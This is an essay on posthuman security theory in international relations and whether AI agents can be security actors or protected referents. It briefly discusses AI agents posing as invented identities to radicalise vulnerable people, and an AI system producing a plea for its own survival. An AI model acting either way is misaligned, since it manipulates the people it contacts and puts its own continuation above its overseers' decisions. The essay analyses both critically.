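# Posthuman security in international relations and its extension to AI agents

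## Actors and referents in security studies, and what posthumanism disputes

Posthuman security is a body of work in international relations (IR), the academic study of world politics. Scholars in this field deny that only humans and the states they build act in security or need it. They wrote first and mostly about animals, ecosystems and the climate. Some have since written about drones, databases and artificial intelligence (AI), but the founding texts contain little about AI, and most of their implications for it have to be inferred.

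The main questions in this subject are who or what acts in security and who or what needs securing. For a long time, IR scholars' answer to both was the state. They debated how much freedom a state has inside the international system, but rarely whether anything non-human could act. In 1989 David Dessler, who took part in that debate, counted it among the "uncontentious truths" of social life that "human agency is the only moving force" behind events. Cudworth and Hobden quote this sentence in *Of Parts and Wholes*, where they argue that agency extends beyond the human.

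### Who declares a threat, and on whose behalf

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), in which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitisation theory. They argue that an issue becomes a security threat when somebody successfully presents it as one. The securitising actor is whoever presents it that way, and the referent object is the thing said to be in danger. The referent object must be "seen to be existentially threatened" and have "a legitimate claim to survival". The actor also demands urgent measures outside the normal rules, and succeeds only if a relevant audience accepts the claim. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, summarises the scheme in three questions: security for whom, from what, and by whom?

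In an epidemic, a government may announce that it must act at once to stop a disease from devastating the population, then close roads and confine people to their homes. The government is the securitizing actor, the population is the referent object and the virus is the threat. The people being protected may oppose the measures. According to *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*, this happened during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014 and 2015, when people in the affected areas strongly opposed emergency measures that were clearly meant to save them.

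Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also had a category called the functional actor, for anyone who greatly influences security decisions without declaring the threat or being the thing at risk. Their examples include arms manufacturers and polluting industries. The category is loosely defined. *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* reports a 2018 email exchange in which Buzan admitted that the term was "pulled out of the air". Most of the book's examples actually have other roles, such as lobbying for emergency measures, carrying them out or posing the threat.

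The broader term "security actor" avoids some of this trouble. It covers whoever or whatever shapes security by threatening, protecting or deciding what counts as a threat. Machines fit this term more easily, since a thing can threaten or protect without declaring anything.

The answer to "security for whom?" had begun to change before 1998. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) introduced the idea of human security in its *Human Development Report 1994*, which equated security with people rather than territories and with development rather than arms. In a passage quoted in E-International Relations' *Human Security at Twenty*, the UNDP complained that the potential for conflict between states had shaped the concept "for too long". A country with well-defended borders, which the older view counted as secure, was insecure under the new one if its people were hungry or afraid of their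 own police.

Buzan argued that the security of states and nations does not reduce to the security of the individuals in them, and he thought human security added little to analysis. The idea still survived in policy. UNDP's *New Threats to Human Security in the Anthropocene* (2022) lists digital technologies among the problems facing people's security, alongside inequality, conflict and struggling healthcare systems. In the report, technology is a source of danger, and people are still the ones to be protected.

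Posthumanists object to that last point. The IR scholar Audra Mitchell, in *Dispatches from the Robot Wars; Or, What is Posthuman Security?* (2014), calls human security the epitome of a "humanist turn" that put one particular image of the human individual at the centre of international ethics. Moving from the state to the person made the referent object smaller but kept it human. Mitchell also doubts that adding other species or things to the list of referents would be enough, because beings that make one another what they are cannot be neatly separated and protected one by one.

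### Posthumanism and transhumanism

In IR, posthumanism usually means the view that humans are not separate from, or the measure of, the other beings and things they live with. It rejects anthropocentrism, the habit of treating humans as the centre of analysis or of moral concern. Many people misunderstand the word "posthuman" at first, and colleagues who heard about Mitchell's research asked when the "intergalactic robot wars" were coming. Most of the cyborgs and uploaded minds that people associate with the word come from transhumanism, the project of enhancing humans by technology.

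The literary theorist Stefan Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, attributes the confusion over "posthumanism" to the two ways of dividing the word. It can be read as "posthuman" plus "ism", meaning talk about a figure who comes after the human, or as "post" plus "humanism", meaning thinking that comes after humanism, the tradition that defined humans as exceptional and radically different from animals and objects. Herbrechter uses the second sense. In his account, the popular story in which people merge with their technology, or in which technology and especially AI replaces them, is transhumanism mislabelled as posthumanism.

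In *Complexity, Ecologism, and Posthuman Politics*, Cudworth and Hobden describe transhumanist hopes as fantasies and as "an intensification of humanism". Transhumanists want longer lives, more happiness and greater intellectual powers for human beings, which keeps human beings at the centre, as humanism does. Cudworth and Hobden apply the same reasoning to the film *Rise of the Planet of the Apes* (2011), in which a chimpanzee called Caesar inherits heightened intelligence from his mother, on whom a laboratory had tested an Alzheimer's treatment, and leads other apes in revolt. They call the film transhumanist because the apes become able to rebel only by acquiring human qualities.

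The film is about apes, but the same test applies to machines. Counting an AI system as an actor because it talks and reasons like a person still uses the human as the measure. In *Complexity, Ecologism, and Posthuman Politics*, Cudworth and Hobden also insist on "important physical boundaries" between machines on one side and humans and other animals on the other, and they fault transhumanists for playing down the gap between bodily existence and computer simulation. For them, including chimpanzees in world politics does not mean including software on the same terms.

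Others draw the line less firmly. Mitchell lists machines and networks among the beings that shape security, and counts transhumanist work on robotics, AI and synthetic biology as one of several starting points for posthuman security. So whether AI belongs to the subject depends partly on whose version of posthumanism one uses.

### The gun as an actant

When IR scholars say that things act, they are usually borrowing from Bruno Latour, the French sociologist of science. Latour uses "actant" to mean anything, human or not, that makes a difference to an outcome, whether or not it has a mind or intentions. The term belongs to actor-network theory, in which researchers explain events by tracing the people and things that jointly bring them about.

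*Are we Posthuman yet?* (Cudworth and Hobden, 2025) illustrates posthumanist thinking with an example from Jonathan Austin, an IR scholar who follows Latour. Austin asks readers whether they think gun control is a good thing. On his account, anyone who says yes is a posthumanist, possibly without knowing it, because they believe that the presence of a gun changes what people do. Austin adds that the presence of safety features in cars, office chairs and teddy bears does too.

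Austin argues that objects can script behaviour, carry patterns of behaviour from place to place, and compel it. He developed the scheme to explain torture, and Cudworth and Hobden apply it to the mobile phone. An app offers its user a small set of moves, such as liking, disliking and replying, and people of different cultures and generations then behave in strikingly similar ways. Some passengers on any London bus also seem unable to put their phones down.

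The gun question does not show that a new philosophy is needed, because a person can favour gun control simply on the grounds that guns are tools that make violent people deadlier. Another of Austin's cases is harder to explain this way. Austin compared Argentina's "death flights" of the 1970s and 1980s, in which the military killed prisoners by throwing them from aircraft, with the flights on which the United States carried suspects during the "war on terror". Austin attributes the differences to the aircraft, since the Americans had safer planes with a longer range, and rejects the more obvious explanation that one government was a dictatorship and the other a democracy. Whether or not Austin is right, researchers could check this claim about what things do against the political explanation.

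Cudworth and Hobden accept that things make a difference, but they do not go nearly as far as Latour. They object to flat ontology, which puts humans, animals and objects on one level with no prior ranking of their powers, because they think it leaves no way to assess who has power over whom. Supporting gun control does not mean holding guns and humans equally responsible for shootings. A gun gives its owner a possibility that other people lack, but in their view this does not amount to agency to cause the shooting. They grant objects only what they call affective agency, an effect on the conditions under which others act, and they think even this depends on the social relations around the object.

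So it takes very little to be an actant. The political theorist Jane Bennett makes a similar case for potato chips, based on how people eat them. A moral agent can bear duties and be blamed for failing in them, and the gun example doesn't show that being an actant is enough to make something a moral agent.

### How the literature developed

Cudworth and Hobden's *Posthuman International Relations* (2011) was the first book-length statement of posthumanism in international relations (IR). Cudworth works on human relations with other animals, and Hobden works on IR theory. They based the book on complexity theory, the study of systems whose interacting parts produce results that nobody could predict from the parts alone. The book treats the international system as one of many such systems, alongside food production and the weather.

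Mitchell then gathered the scattered work under the name "posthuman security", at a workshop at the University of York and in the July 2014 essay about the robot wars. The discussion included Cudworth and Hobden's research, work on the destruction of cities and on mass extinction, and the roboticist Alan Winfield's work on the ethics of AI and robot swarms. Mitchell called posthuman security an umbrella term and conceded that most of the thinkers it covers would not like to be called posthumanists.

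At a 2015 roundtable in Sicily, during the European International Studies Association's convention, some participants said that anything short of eliminating anthropocentric thinking from IR merely reproduced the existing order. Others replied that removing humanity from a discussion of security was neither possible nor desirable. Mitchell sided mostly with the second group, and describes the exchange in a chapter of Eroukhmanoff and Harker's *Reflections on the Posthuman in International Relations* (2017), which grew out of the roundtable.

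A larger collection, Cudworth, Hobden and Kavalski's *Posthuman Dialogues in International Relations*, followed in 2018. Its fourteen chapters include studies of worms, fish, forests, genetically modified crops, cyborgs in arms control and the visualisation of battlefields. No chapter title mentions artificial intelligence. In a 2025 survey of the field, Cudworth and Hobden sorted the work into three groups, on things, animals and relations. They gave AI a few sentences under "things", stressing that whatever intelligence such systems have comes from human labour and collective knowledge.

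### AI agents

AI systems have changed a good deal since the founding texts. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little human supervision. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe 2026), a study from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, similarly defines an agent as a system that performs tasks on behalf of a user or another system by designing its own workflow. Present agents write, test and debug software, monitor networks for intrusions and divide work among themselves. The strongest now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Rickli and Knappe were more cautious in April 2026, citing an experimental company staffed entirely by agents, where the best completed only a quarter of their tasks.

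"Agency" has two meanings here. Rickli and Knappe treat it as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the better it adapts and the less help it needs. Cudworth and Hobden use the word to mean a being's or thing's place in social relations and its ability to maintain or change them. A high score on the first measure would not show that an AI system has agency in the second sense. Rickli and Knappe say that today's agents pursue broad goals that humans set, and they describe this as humans exercising their own agency by delegating.

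An AI agent that finds a flaw in a power company's software is clearly an actant, but it is less clear whether it is itself a security actor or a tool that the people who set its goal are using to threaten or protect the company. If the agent flags an intruder as a threat, someone must also judge whether it has made a decision or only informed the person who makes it.

The other question is whether an AI agent could be a referent object, which the 1998 definition requires to have a legitimate claim to survival. A company that guards its model against theft is protecting property, and a government that defends a data centre is usually protecting the people who depend on it. Neither has granted the agent such a claim. Whether an agent can act also doesn't settle whether it is entitled to protection. A virus can upend every state's security policy without being entitled to protection, and a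 newborn child is entitled to protection before it has done anything.

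## Cudworth and Hobden on agency beyond the human

Erika Cudworth and Stephen Hobden approach non-human agency through systems theory. In *Posthuman International Relations* (2011), they start with complexity and apply it to international systems and the global food industry before turning to ecology and politics. They develop the argument in two articles, *Complexity, Ecologism, and Posthuman Politics* (2013) and *Of Parts and Wholes*.

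### From open systems to non-human agency

A complex adaptive system is a set of units that interact enough to produce patterns, and it changes in response to its surroundings. States form such a system, as do the cells of a body. Anyone studying a system has to draw a boundary around it, but in *Of Parts and Wholes* Cudworth and Hobden call the boundary notional, because things keep crossing it. A human body takes in plants and animals as food, viruses invade it, and the economy limits what it can do. Such systems are open, and each is part of the environment of all the others.

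These systems are also non-linear, which means that the same cause need not have the same effect twice and a small action can have very large results. Many IR theorists have assumed otherwise. Kenneth Waltz expected a regular relationship between the number of great powers and the character of world politics, and supporters of democratic peace theory hold that democracies don't fight each other. Cudworth and Hobden accept that such regularities occur but expect few to last, partly because feedback can pull a system back towards balance or push it further away.

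The whole also changes its parts. Membership has transformed the states that founded the European Union, and the Union has changed along with them. Nobody could take a rainforest apart and put it back together.

Cudworth and Hobden agree with the French thinker Edgar Morin that such systems will remain unpredictable. Morin used the term "restricted" complexity for the approach of researchers who hope that enough data and computing power will eventually yield laws for these systems. Cudworth and Hobden also argue that societies are complex in the same literal sense as ecosystems, and they reject the view that complexity is only a metaphor when applied to people. They add that researchers need special methods to study societies because humans are capable of abstract thought.

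Few people would dispute that, if the international system is open, the behaviour of states alone cannot fully explain world politics, since harvests, weather and disease also affect it. The claim that non-humans have agency needs a further premise, because a traditional scholar can agree that a drought helped to start a war and still regard the drought as a circumstance in which humans acted. Cudworth and Hobden supply the premise at the end of *Of Parts and Wholes*, where they define agency as "the potential to alter structures". A drought can have agency in this sense, but not if agents must have intentions, and complexity theory offers no way to choose between the two definitions. The case for the broader definition depends on whether it is useful, and much of Cudworth and Hobden's work is devoted to dividing agency into kinds that behave differently.

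### Complex ecologism

Complexity theory has no politics of its own, and people in business studies have used it as readily as Marxists have. Cudworth and Hobden add a politics to it, "complex ecologism". They claim that human domination of nature and the domination of some humans by others interlock, so nobody can properly understand either alone.

Cudworth and Hobden draw their position from several schools of green thought. Deep ecologists see living things as knots in a web of relations, and hold that Western societies systematically treat other species as means to human ends. In *Complexity, Ecologism, and Posthuman Politics*, Cudworth and Hobden accept this but object that deep ecologists overlook inequality among humans. To account for hierarchies of class, gender and ethnicity, they turn to socialists, feminists, postcolonial writers and the anarchist Murray Bookchin. They treat each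 hierarchy as a complex system that is distinct enough to study separately but always shapes the others.

People who want to exclude a group of humans often describe it as bestial, and the description works only because animals already rank so low. Cudworth and Hobden give the example of the phrase "feral underclass", which was used in Britain in 2011.

Cudworth and Hobden describe power within a system using the biological idea of a "fitness landscape", the conditions that make an organism more or less likely to survive. They point out in their 2011 book that nuclear weapons dramatically altered this landscape for states, and that strong economies use free-trade rules to tilt it in their favour. A weapon can therefore change what is possible for everybody, though some actors have far more influence than others over which weapons exist.

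Cudworth and Hobden recommend precaution and humility in policy because the effects of a decision can spread into systems its makers never considered. They also object to "environmental security", in which governments treat nature as something outside society for them to manage.

### Three kinds of agency

Cudworth and Hobden base their scheme on the British sociologist Margaret Archer's distinction between actors and agents. For Archer, an actor is an individual, while agents are groups of people with the same life chances. According to Carrigan's summary in *Human Beings, Social Agents and Social Actors* (2013), primary agents share a social position that none of them chose, and corporate agents have organised collectively. Social position strongly affects what a person is likely to become, without dictating it. Archer's example is how few female Asian home-workers ever reach university.

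Cudworth and Hobden see no reason, apart from religious belief or prejudice, to limit primary agency to humans. A laboratory chimpanzee, like a human, is born into a position it didn't choose, and humans control the resources around it. They rename primary agency "reproductive agency", which means acting within inherited social relations in ways that mostly keep those relations going, and they attribute it to things as well as to humans and other animals.

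Corporate agency becomes transformative agency, the struggle to change how a society organises itself and shares out its resources. Caesar, the chimpanzee in *Rise of the Planet of the Apes*, moves from corporate to transformative agency when he complains to an orangutan in sign language about his captivity and then organises a breakout.

Cudworth and Hobden add a category, affective agency, for beings and things that are too unlike humans to fit Archer's scheme but still affect the conditions under which others act. Their examples are global warming and a viral pandemic.

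### Whether transformative agency needs language

Archer wrote about human social movements and, as Cudworth and Hobden put it, "would have no truck with animals". The sociologists Bob Carter and Nickie Charles apply her scheme to animals and conclude that animals have only primary agency. Before a group can organise against its position, its members have to recognise that they share it, work out why, and judge what political action could change. Carter and Charles think all of this requires language. Like Archer, they hold that people reflect on their lives through an "internal conversation", in which they ask and answer their own questions, and that a creature without language cannot do this.

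Cudworth and Hobden deny that language is necessary for agency. The primatologist Frans de Waal observed chimpanzees that had both a formal system of rank and networks of influence, in which they built coalitions and exchanged favours. The chimpanzees also escaped from their enclosure as a group. Other research suggests that some animals plan ahead without language. Cudworth and Hobden accept that only humans have grammatical language, but they don't think its absence rules out all other ways of acting together.

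The escape comes closest of these examples to transformative agency, but it still falls short. The chimpanzees cooperated to get out, but Cudworth and Hobden concede that they did not challenge human domination. Carter and Charles would say this is because chimpanzees can't know they are subordinate. Cudworth and Hobden reply that a chimpanzee born in captivity might know it perfectly well but be unable to do anything about it. This is a fair point, but it only keeps the possibility open. Cudworth and Hobden write that "we do not know" whether any animals are capable of such reflection, and that Archer, Carter and Charles don't know either.

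Cudworth and Hobden are more cautious in *Complexity, Ecologism, and Posthuman Politics*. They agree with Carter and Charles that many animals may be "agentic beings" but usually cannot exercise agency, and that any political influence animals have comes through human campaigners.

Strangely, a language model (an AI system that produces text) would meet the language criterion more easily than a chimpanzee. In *Friendship Between Human Beings and AI Robots?* (2021), Archer came close to accepting this. She argued that an AI system able to speak and listen could also do so with itself, asking a question, drafting an answer and then looking for better words. She saw nothing in this that would permanently exclude a robot from reflection. By contrast, she wrote that people can call dogs companions only metaphorically, because it is the owners who imagine a shared purpose.

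But Archer held that being a person takes more than language. It also requires a body (not necessarily a human one), a first-person perspective, the ability to reflect, and concerns that move one to act. Ábrahám (2025), in *Personhood in the digital realm*, also emphasises that she put practice before language, since people form a sense of self by engaging actively with the world. A chimpanzee fits much of this account, since it has a body, grows up handling objects and dealing with other chimpanzees, and seems to care about its rank. A language model's fluency is not evidence that it has a first-person perspective or concerns.

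Archer thought a machine might go through the steps towards a self in a different order. She imagined a robot, Ali, helping a scientist, Homer, to research a tumour. Ali starts by processing data, later finds and adopts new software on its own initiative, and develops a self out of the partnership. The story relies on abilities Archer gave the robot at the outset, including continuous learning and some capacity to adapt itself. Porpora, in *On robophilia and robophobia*, questions the minor role she assigned to emotion and sentience.

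Even if Ali were a person, it would not be a corporate agent, because it has nobody to organise with. Archer complained that designers confined the most intelligent robots to serving individual people, which worked against any AI "social movements". AI agents now work in teams, but dividing up a job someone else has set is very different from organising to change one's position in society.

### Power and flat ontology

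In *Of Parts and Wholes*, Cudworth and Hobden use cattle to show how flat ontology obscures power. John Law, another actor-network theorist, describes farmers and cattle as part of a web of relations that makes them different from each other. Cudworth and Hobden object that cattle have bodies and powers of their own, whatever web they are in. They also ask whether farmers and cattle are joint producers of food, or whether the cattle are living commodities in a worldwide meat and milk industry, without which their breeds would not exist. To decide, a researcher has to treat farmers and cattle differently and ask which controls the other.

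A follower of Latour could answer that flatness is only a rule for starting research. Someone who traces the connections on a farm without assuming who is in charge will soon notice who owns the fences and who goes to slaughter. The objection is more damaging to accounts that establish only that everything acts. Cudworth and Hobden accuse Jane Bennett of something like this. Bennett describes an electricity grid as an assemblage, a working combination of people, things and practices that produces effects none of them produces alone, and says that it acts. Cudworth and Hobden reply that she means only that the grid has an impact.

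Cudworth and Hobden's affective agency is also a kind of impact, so they differ from Bennett less than they suggest. They define it as "a systemic impact that is collective and significant", and say it must alter the conditions that other beings and things face. They locate it in the relations between systems rather than in the thing itself. This definition excludes many trivial effects but still allows mindless things to have agency.

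### Dogs, drones and human labour

In 2013, Cudworth and Hobden drew a physical boundary between living beings and machines. They return to it in *Are we Posthuman yet?* (2025), where they contrast dogs with guns and drones. Dogs have helped to clear mines in Ukraine, and Cudworth and Hobden argue that such a dog is not a tool, because it is sentient, has its own view of the world, and works with a handler to change something, using skills it learned in training. They call this transformative agency.

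The term has a looser meaning here. A dog that finds mines is shaping its circumstances, but it isn't struggling over who gets what. Cudworth and Hobden add that the animals have little choice, since humans select them for their useful characteristics.

Cudworth and Hobden are much less willing to attribute agency to drones. They ask who is liable when an autonomous drone kills someone: the drone, its programmer, the commander who launched it, or the government that authorised the conflict. They don't answer directly, but they have just discussed Lauren Wilcox's study of drone warfare, in which coders, databases and military commands all help to produce a target. It would be odd to single out the drone when so many others are involved. But something can have agency without being liable. Cudworth and Hobden say that a mine-clearing dog acts, though nobody would hold it liable.

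Their other argument, that AI owes its intelligence to human labour, comes from Matteo Pasquinelli, who wrote a social history of AI. Cudworth and Hobden conclude from it that machines and software do not exist as autonomous entities. The argument is a good reason to look for the people behind an AI system, but it can't distinguish a drone from a dog, because mine-clearing dogs also owe their skills to human labour, in the form of training. The contrast depends on sentience, and Cudworth and Hobden don't discuss how anyone would establish whether an AI system is sentient.

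In 2025 they also shift the emphasis of affective agency from the size of an effect to its source. In *Of Parts and Wholes* the term meant a system-wide impact, on the scale of a pandemic. Now a thing may have affective agency because it is part of social relations that "enable" it to have an effect as an object. The later version fits guns and phones better than it fits the climate, and it implies that any agency a machine has comes from people.

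### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Cudworth and Hobden do not test their three categories on a current AI system. The application below to a recent case is an inference from their definitions.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased AI models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also moving their own systems to newer, unaffected standards by the first half of 2027, a change they had expected to take several years.

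Accounts differ on who made the discovery. The companies' statement credits "researchers" with finding the weaknesses, while ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) credits the models. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which announced different findings in July, had taken a middle course by saying that researchers discovered improved attacks "using" one of its models. Cudworth and Hobden's scheme at least shifts attention from the choice of verb to what the models' work changed and for whom.

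Reproductive agency is easy to find in the models, because their work helped to maintain an existing arrangement. The models exist inside companies that own them, and their results went to company researchers and then to the government, which discussed with the companies what to disclose. The computers the models ran on also helped to maintain this arrangement, so we learn very little about AI from the fact that the models pass this test.

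There is no evidence of transformative agency in the original sense. Knowing about a flaw in widely used cryptography is a source of power, and the discovery changed who has that power, but the companies and officials decided who that would be. To show transformative agency, a model would have had to contest their decision in some way, and Anthropic and OpenAI describe nothing of the kind. Even finding the flaw without human help would only have been success at a task. The models are harder to exclude under the looser usage of 2025. Like the dogs, they use what they learned in training and work with people to change something. Cudworth and Hobden would have to rely on sentience to distinguish the models from the dogs.

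Affective agency fits best, at least in the earlier sense. The discovery has altered conditions well beyond the laboratories, since the companies have changed their plans and the government wants everyone else to move faster too. These changes came from the discovery rather than from the weaknesses themselves, which are mathematical and have always existed. On the 2025 account, the models' results mattered because companies had paid for the tests, officials took the warning seriously and much of the internet relies on the cryptography in question.

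If human mathematicians had found the same flaws unaided, the rush to replace the cryptography would presumably have been much the same. The models' contribution would then be that the flaws were found sooner, or found at all. Outsiders cannot yet judge how large that contribution was, because the companies are withholding their methods and exact timelines.

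## Whether a machine can be what security protects

Whether an AI agent could be a referent object depends partly on what counts as harm. Audra Mitchell developed an account of harm by thinking about wars, pollution and extinction.

### Harm to worlds

*Only human?* (Mitchell, 2014) draws on interviews with survivors of Mozambique's civil war, conducted in the early 1990s by the anthropologist Carolyn Nordstrom. The survivors described torture and killing, but also mourned their fields, animals and belongings, their routines of farming and eating, and the ancestors whose spirits they believed were in the landscape. Mitchell says they had lost a world, meaning a collection of different beings that make one another what they are. The idea comes from the French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy, who wrote that "we would not be 'humans' if there were not 'dogs' and 'stones'". If this is right, a list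 of the individuals who suffered cannot fully describe the harm, because some of it is harm to the relations between them.

The obvious response is to expand the list of what security protects. The philosopher Paola Cavalieri would extend human rights to any being that has goals and wants to achieve them, which probably includes all vertebrates. Alasdair Cochrane would extend them to all sentient beings. Others defend objects because human life depends on them. Martin Coward argues that the attacks on Sarajevo and Mostar during the Bosnian war were attempts to destroy the conditions in which different ethnic groups had lived together.

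Mitchell objects that this approach decides in advance which kinds of being count, so anything left out gets no protection, however much it matters in a particular place. Mitchell also thinks that adding up losses separately misses the connections between them. The Watson Institute's Costs of War project, for example, counts the Iraq war's harms to people, animals and the environment as separate losses.

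Mitchell's main example is the pollution that the oil company Texaco-Chevron left in the Ecuadorian rainforest, where it dumped toxic waste in more than 900 unlined pits. People developed cancer, animals drowned in the pits, and five indigenous groups lost some or all of their territory. In 2011 a court in Ecuador awarded $18.2 billion in damages, partly to clean the soil and water and partly for a "community cultural reconstruction program". Mitchell objects that the court treated the harm as damage to human interests that money could repair, when a whole way of living together had been lost. Mitchell calls this kind of loss "mundicide", the destruction of a world.

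Mundicide is a vivid idea, but it gives little guidance on what to do. Mitchell says that it need not be a legal category and doesn't prescribe particular actions. The concept also doesn't distinguish good worlds from bad ones. A slave plantation, for example, was a dense web of relations among people, crops, animals and tools, and abolition destroyed it. In the essay about the robot wars, Mitchell concedes a related difficulty, that harm is hard to distinguish from change because worlds change as their members live and die.

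People can accept all of this and still judge from a human point of view. Mitchell defends "weak anthropocentrism", in which values come from people but need not be about what is useful to them. For example, someone can value a gorilla or a forest without wanting anything from it.

### The workshop and the robot project

According to Mitchell, participants at the 2014 York workshop strongly agreed that a posthumanist approach "means challenging the fundamental basis of security, not just adding new referent objects". They thought the pursuit of security tends to work against change and disorder, which are everywhere, but they kept the word "security" because it let them discuss violence and harm. They also debated whether they needed an ethics at all, since ethics might be too rooted in anthropocentrism to be useful. They preferred "attunement", a habit of noticing and responding to other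 beings, to formal rules.

Mitchell's own research project had a more practical aim. In *Posthuman Security*, Mitchell proposed an ethical framework to help security actors deal with non-humans in wars and disasters. *Dr Audra Mitchell* (2013), a profile from the Independent Social Research Foundation, which funded the work, gives the same description. In it, Mitchell writes that actants can create threats and "may be owed protection from humans in their own right".

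In the next sentence, robots kill combatants and clear mines, while the things to be protected are "animals, artefacts and ecosystems". A robot is an artefact, so the wording could include robots. But the artefacts Mitchell discusses in *Only human?* are mostly things like homes, public buildings and cultural treasures, which matter because of the human lives and memories connected with them.

Protecting a mine-clearing robot for its own sake would be awkward, because people send it into a minefield so that a mine that explodes destroys a robot and not a person. If the robot had a claim to protection, people would have to justify sending it, as they arguably should already when they send dogs.

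The workshop's conclusion and the project description can be reconciled. The participants objected to *just* adding referents, so they could add some while also changing how people think about harm. "In their own right" may mean only that a thing's claim to protection doesn't depend on its usefulness, which can be true even if its relations make it what it is. In *Only human?* Mitchell combines the two ideas by keeping the category of protected things permanently open, so nobody decides beforehand which kinds of being qualify. Mitchell follows the philosopher Thomas Birch, who called this "giving others of all sorts a chance to reveal their value".

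The promise of a framework is harder to reconcile with the workshop, because an officer deciding whether to risk soldiers to recover a robot needs an order of priority, and attunement doesn't supply one. Mitchell had made much the same complaint about new materialists, theorists such as Jane Bennett who emphasise the liveliness of matter. If every disaster is unique, Mitchell argued, people in an emergency have to start from scratch. By 2017, in a chapter for E-IR (E-International Relations), Mitchell was describing "posthuman security" as a swarm of lines of thought that often conflict, rather than a theory or framework.

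### Environmental security and its parallel in AI

In *Beyond Environmental Security*, Cudworth and Hobden make a similar complaint about how security scholars treat the environment. Some scholars study resource shortages as a cause of war, some study environmental damage as a danger to people, and some study human activity as a danger to the biosphere. Cudworth and Hobden prefer the last group, who at least see social life as part of ecology. But they argue that the literature as a whole tends to separate humans from nature and treat each as either a threat to the other or threatened by it. The word "environment" makes this worse by lumping together an enormous variety of plants and animals that have little in common except not being human.

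Cudworth and Hobden also have practical worries about treating the environment as a security matter. Doing so gives responsibility for it to states, which built the economies that burn so much carbon. They repeat Simon Dalby's remark that this may be a case of foxes guarding chickens. This approach may also encourage governments to seek military solutions.

Cudworth and Hobden don't extend the argument to AI, but the comparison is easy to make because security writers often treat AI as a threat. *When AI Agents Recruit*, published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the danger of "agentic proselytisers", AI agents that could find people vulnerable to radicalisation, contact them under invented identities and keep up personal conversations with many of them at once. Ariadna Petri, an IR researcher, lists "algorithmic governance" with ecological damage and global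 inequality among the pressures that existing ways of protecting people have not kept up with. A company guarding its models against theft, by contrast, treats AI as an asset.

Describing AI only in these two ways repeats part of the mistake. "AI" is as broad a term as "the environment", and talk of AI threatening humanity makes it easy to forget the people who build it, sell it and choose its targets. But describing a threat doesn't have to have this effect. The RSIS article ends with proposals for AI providers, online platforms and security agencies, all of which are run by people.

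AI agents also differ from the environment in how humans depend on them. *Complexity, Ecologism, and Posthuman Politics*, by Cudworth and Hobden, says that the environment is not "out there" but "with" and "in here", because human life has always depended on other species. People lived without AI agents until very recently, and Cudworth and Hobden regard AI as the product of human labour, and so as dependent on humans. Someone who stops separating humans from nature therefore has a reason to look after the biosphere, but doing the same with AI gives them a reason to look for the workers and owners behind it, not to protect the software.

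### Three reasons to protect an AI agent

If an attacker tried to delete an AI agent that a hospital uses to schedule operations and staff, the hospital could have three quite different reasons for defending the agent.

The agent may simply be a valuable asset, which cost money and without which operations will run late. *The Meaning of 'Security'* includes such assets, since it lists wetlands, heritage languages and critical infrastructure among the things that states protect. Data can be a referent too, and an attacker can destroy them by damaging the equipment that stores them or by disrupting the social practices that give them meaning. An AI agent easily qualifies as a referent in this sense, but so does ordinary equipment such as the hospital's boiler. Mitchell calls such things "indirect referent objects", because people secure them for the sake of other people.

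The hospital might also see the agent as part of a set of relations worth protecting. Over several years the nurses, surgeons and patients have adapted to it, and a replacement would not restore the way they worked together. Mitchell's argument about worlds supports this reason, and Mitchell counts machines among the beings that make up worlds. In the E-IR chapter, Mitchell praises Anthony Burke's "security cosmopolitanism" for its attention to technological systems as well as human and organic ones. But the definition of insecurity Mitchell quotes from Burke covers serious harm to human beings, communities and ecosystems, and does not mention machines.

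Darian Meacham's *The Subjects of Posthuman IR* (2017) supports a more human-centred version. Meacham describes the human subject as an ecology, made up partly of gut bacteria, technologies such as writing and institutions such as human rights, and he thinks security should maintain that ecology. He also asks whether algorithms might upset its balance. One of his examples is "algocracy", John Danaher's term for algorithms taking over political decisions and leaving people less room to participate. On this view, an AI agent would presumably deserve protection only while it supported the human capacities that people value.

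Cudworth and Hobden agree that machines can be understood only within relations, but they don't propose protecting machines. They would probably want to know who has power over whom in the hospital before defending its arrangements. If managers had brought in the agent to get more hours out of the nurses, the nurses might be glad if it were removed.

The hospital could also protect the agent for the agent's own sake. If the hospital had closed and nobody used or missed the agent, deleting it would deprive no one else of anything and disrupt no way of life. Only a claim of the agent's own could then count against deleting it.

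Nobody in the posthuman security literature appears to have argued that any present AI agent has such a claim. In their 2025 survey, Cudworth and Hobden mention no one who has. Mitchell comes closest, with the permanently open category and the remark that actants may be owed protection in their own right, but applies neither to an AI system. Mitchell also discusses the geographer Nigel Clark's ethic of gratitude towards the Earth, which might include welcoming "transhumans, hybrids or post-human organisms" even if they endangered existing forms of human life. A hybrid could be part machine, but the passage is about welcoming new kinds of being in general and contains no argument for including software.

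The open category would at least allow someone to argue that a machine can be what security protects. Of the tests for moral inclusion that Mitchell reviews, an AI agent comes closest to passing Cavalieri's because it pursues goals, though it is much less clear whether it *wants* to achieve them. It would also be hard to know when an agent had revealed its value in Birch's sense, because a system trained on human writing could produce a moving plea for its own survival even if it had nothing to lose.

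### Whether security can do without the human

Elke Schwarz (2017), in *Hybridity and Humility*, thinks people already defer too much to machines. When people judge everyone by how well each functions, the human starts to look like "a weak link in the human-machine chain". Schwarz wants people to resist this attitude, which the philosopher Günther Anders called "Promethean shame", the shame of being less perfect than the machines one has made. She finds it in the work of Ronald Arkin, a military roboticist who considers the human the weakest link in the kill chain and wants to build an "ethical governor" into lethal robots. She objects that once engineers code ethics into a weapon, people stop asking whether it is right to kill and ask only whether the machine would do it better than a soldier.

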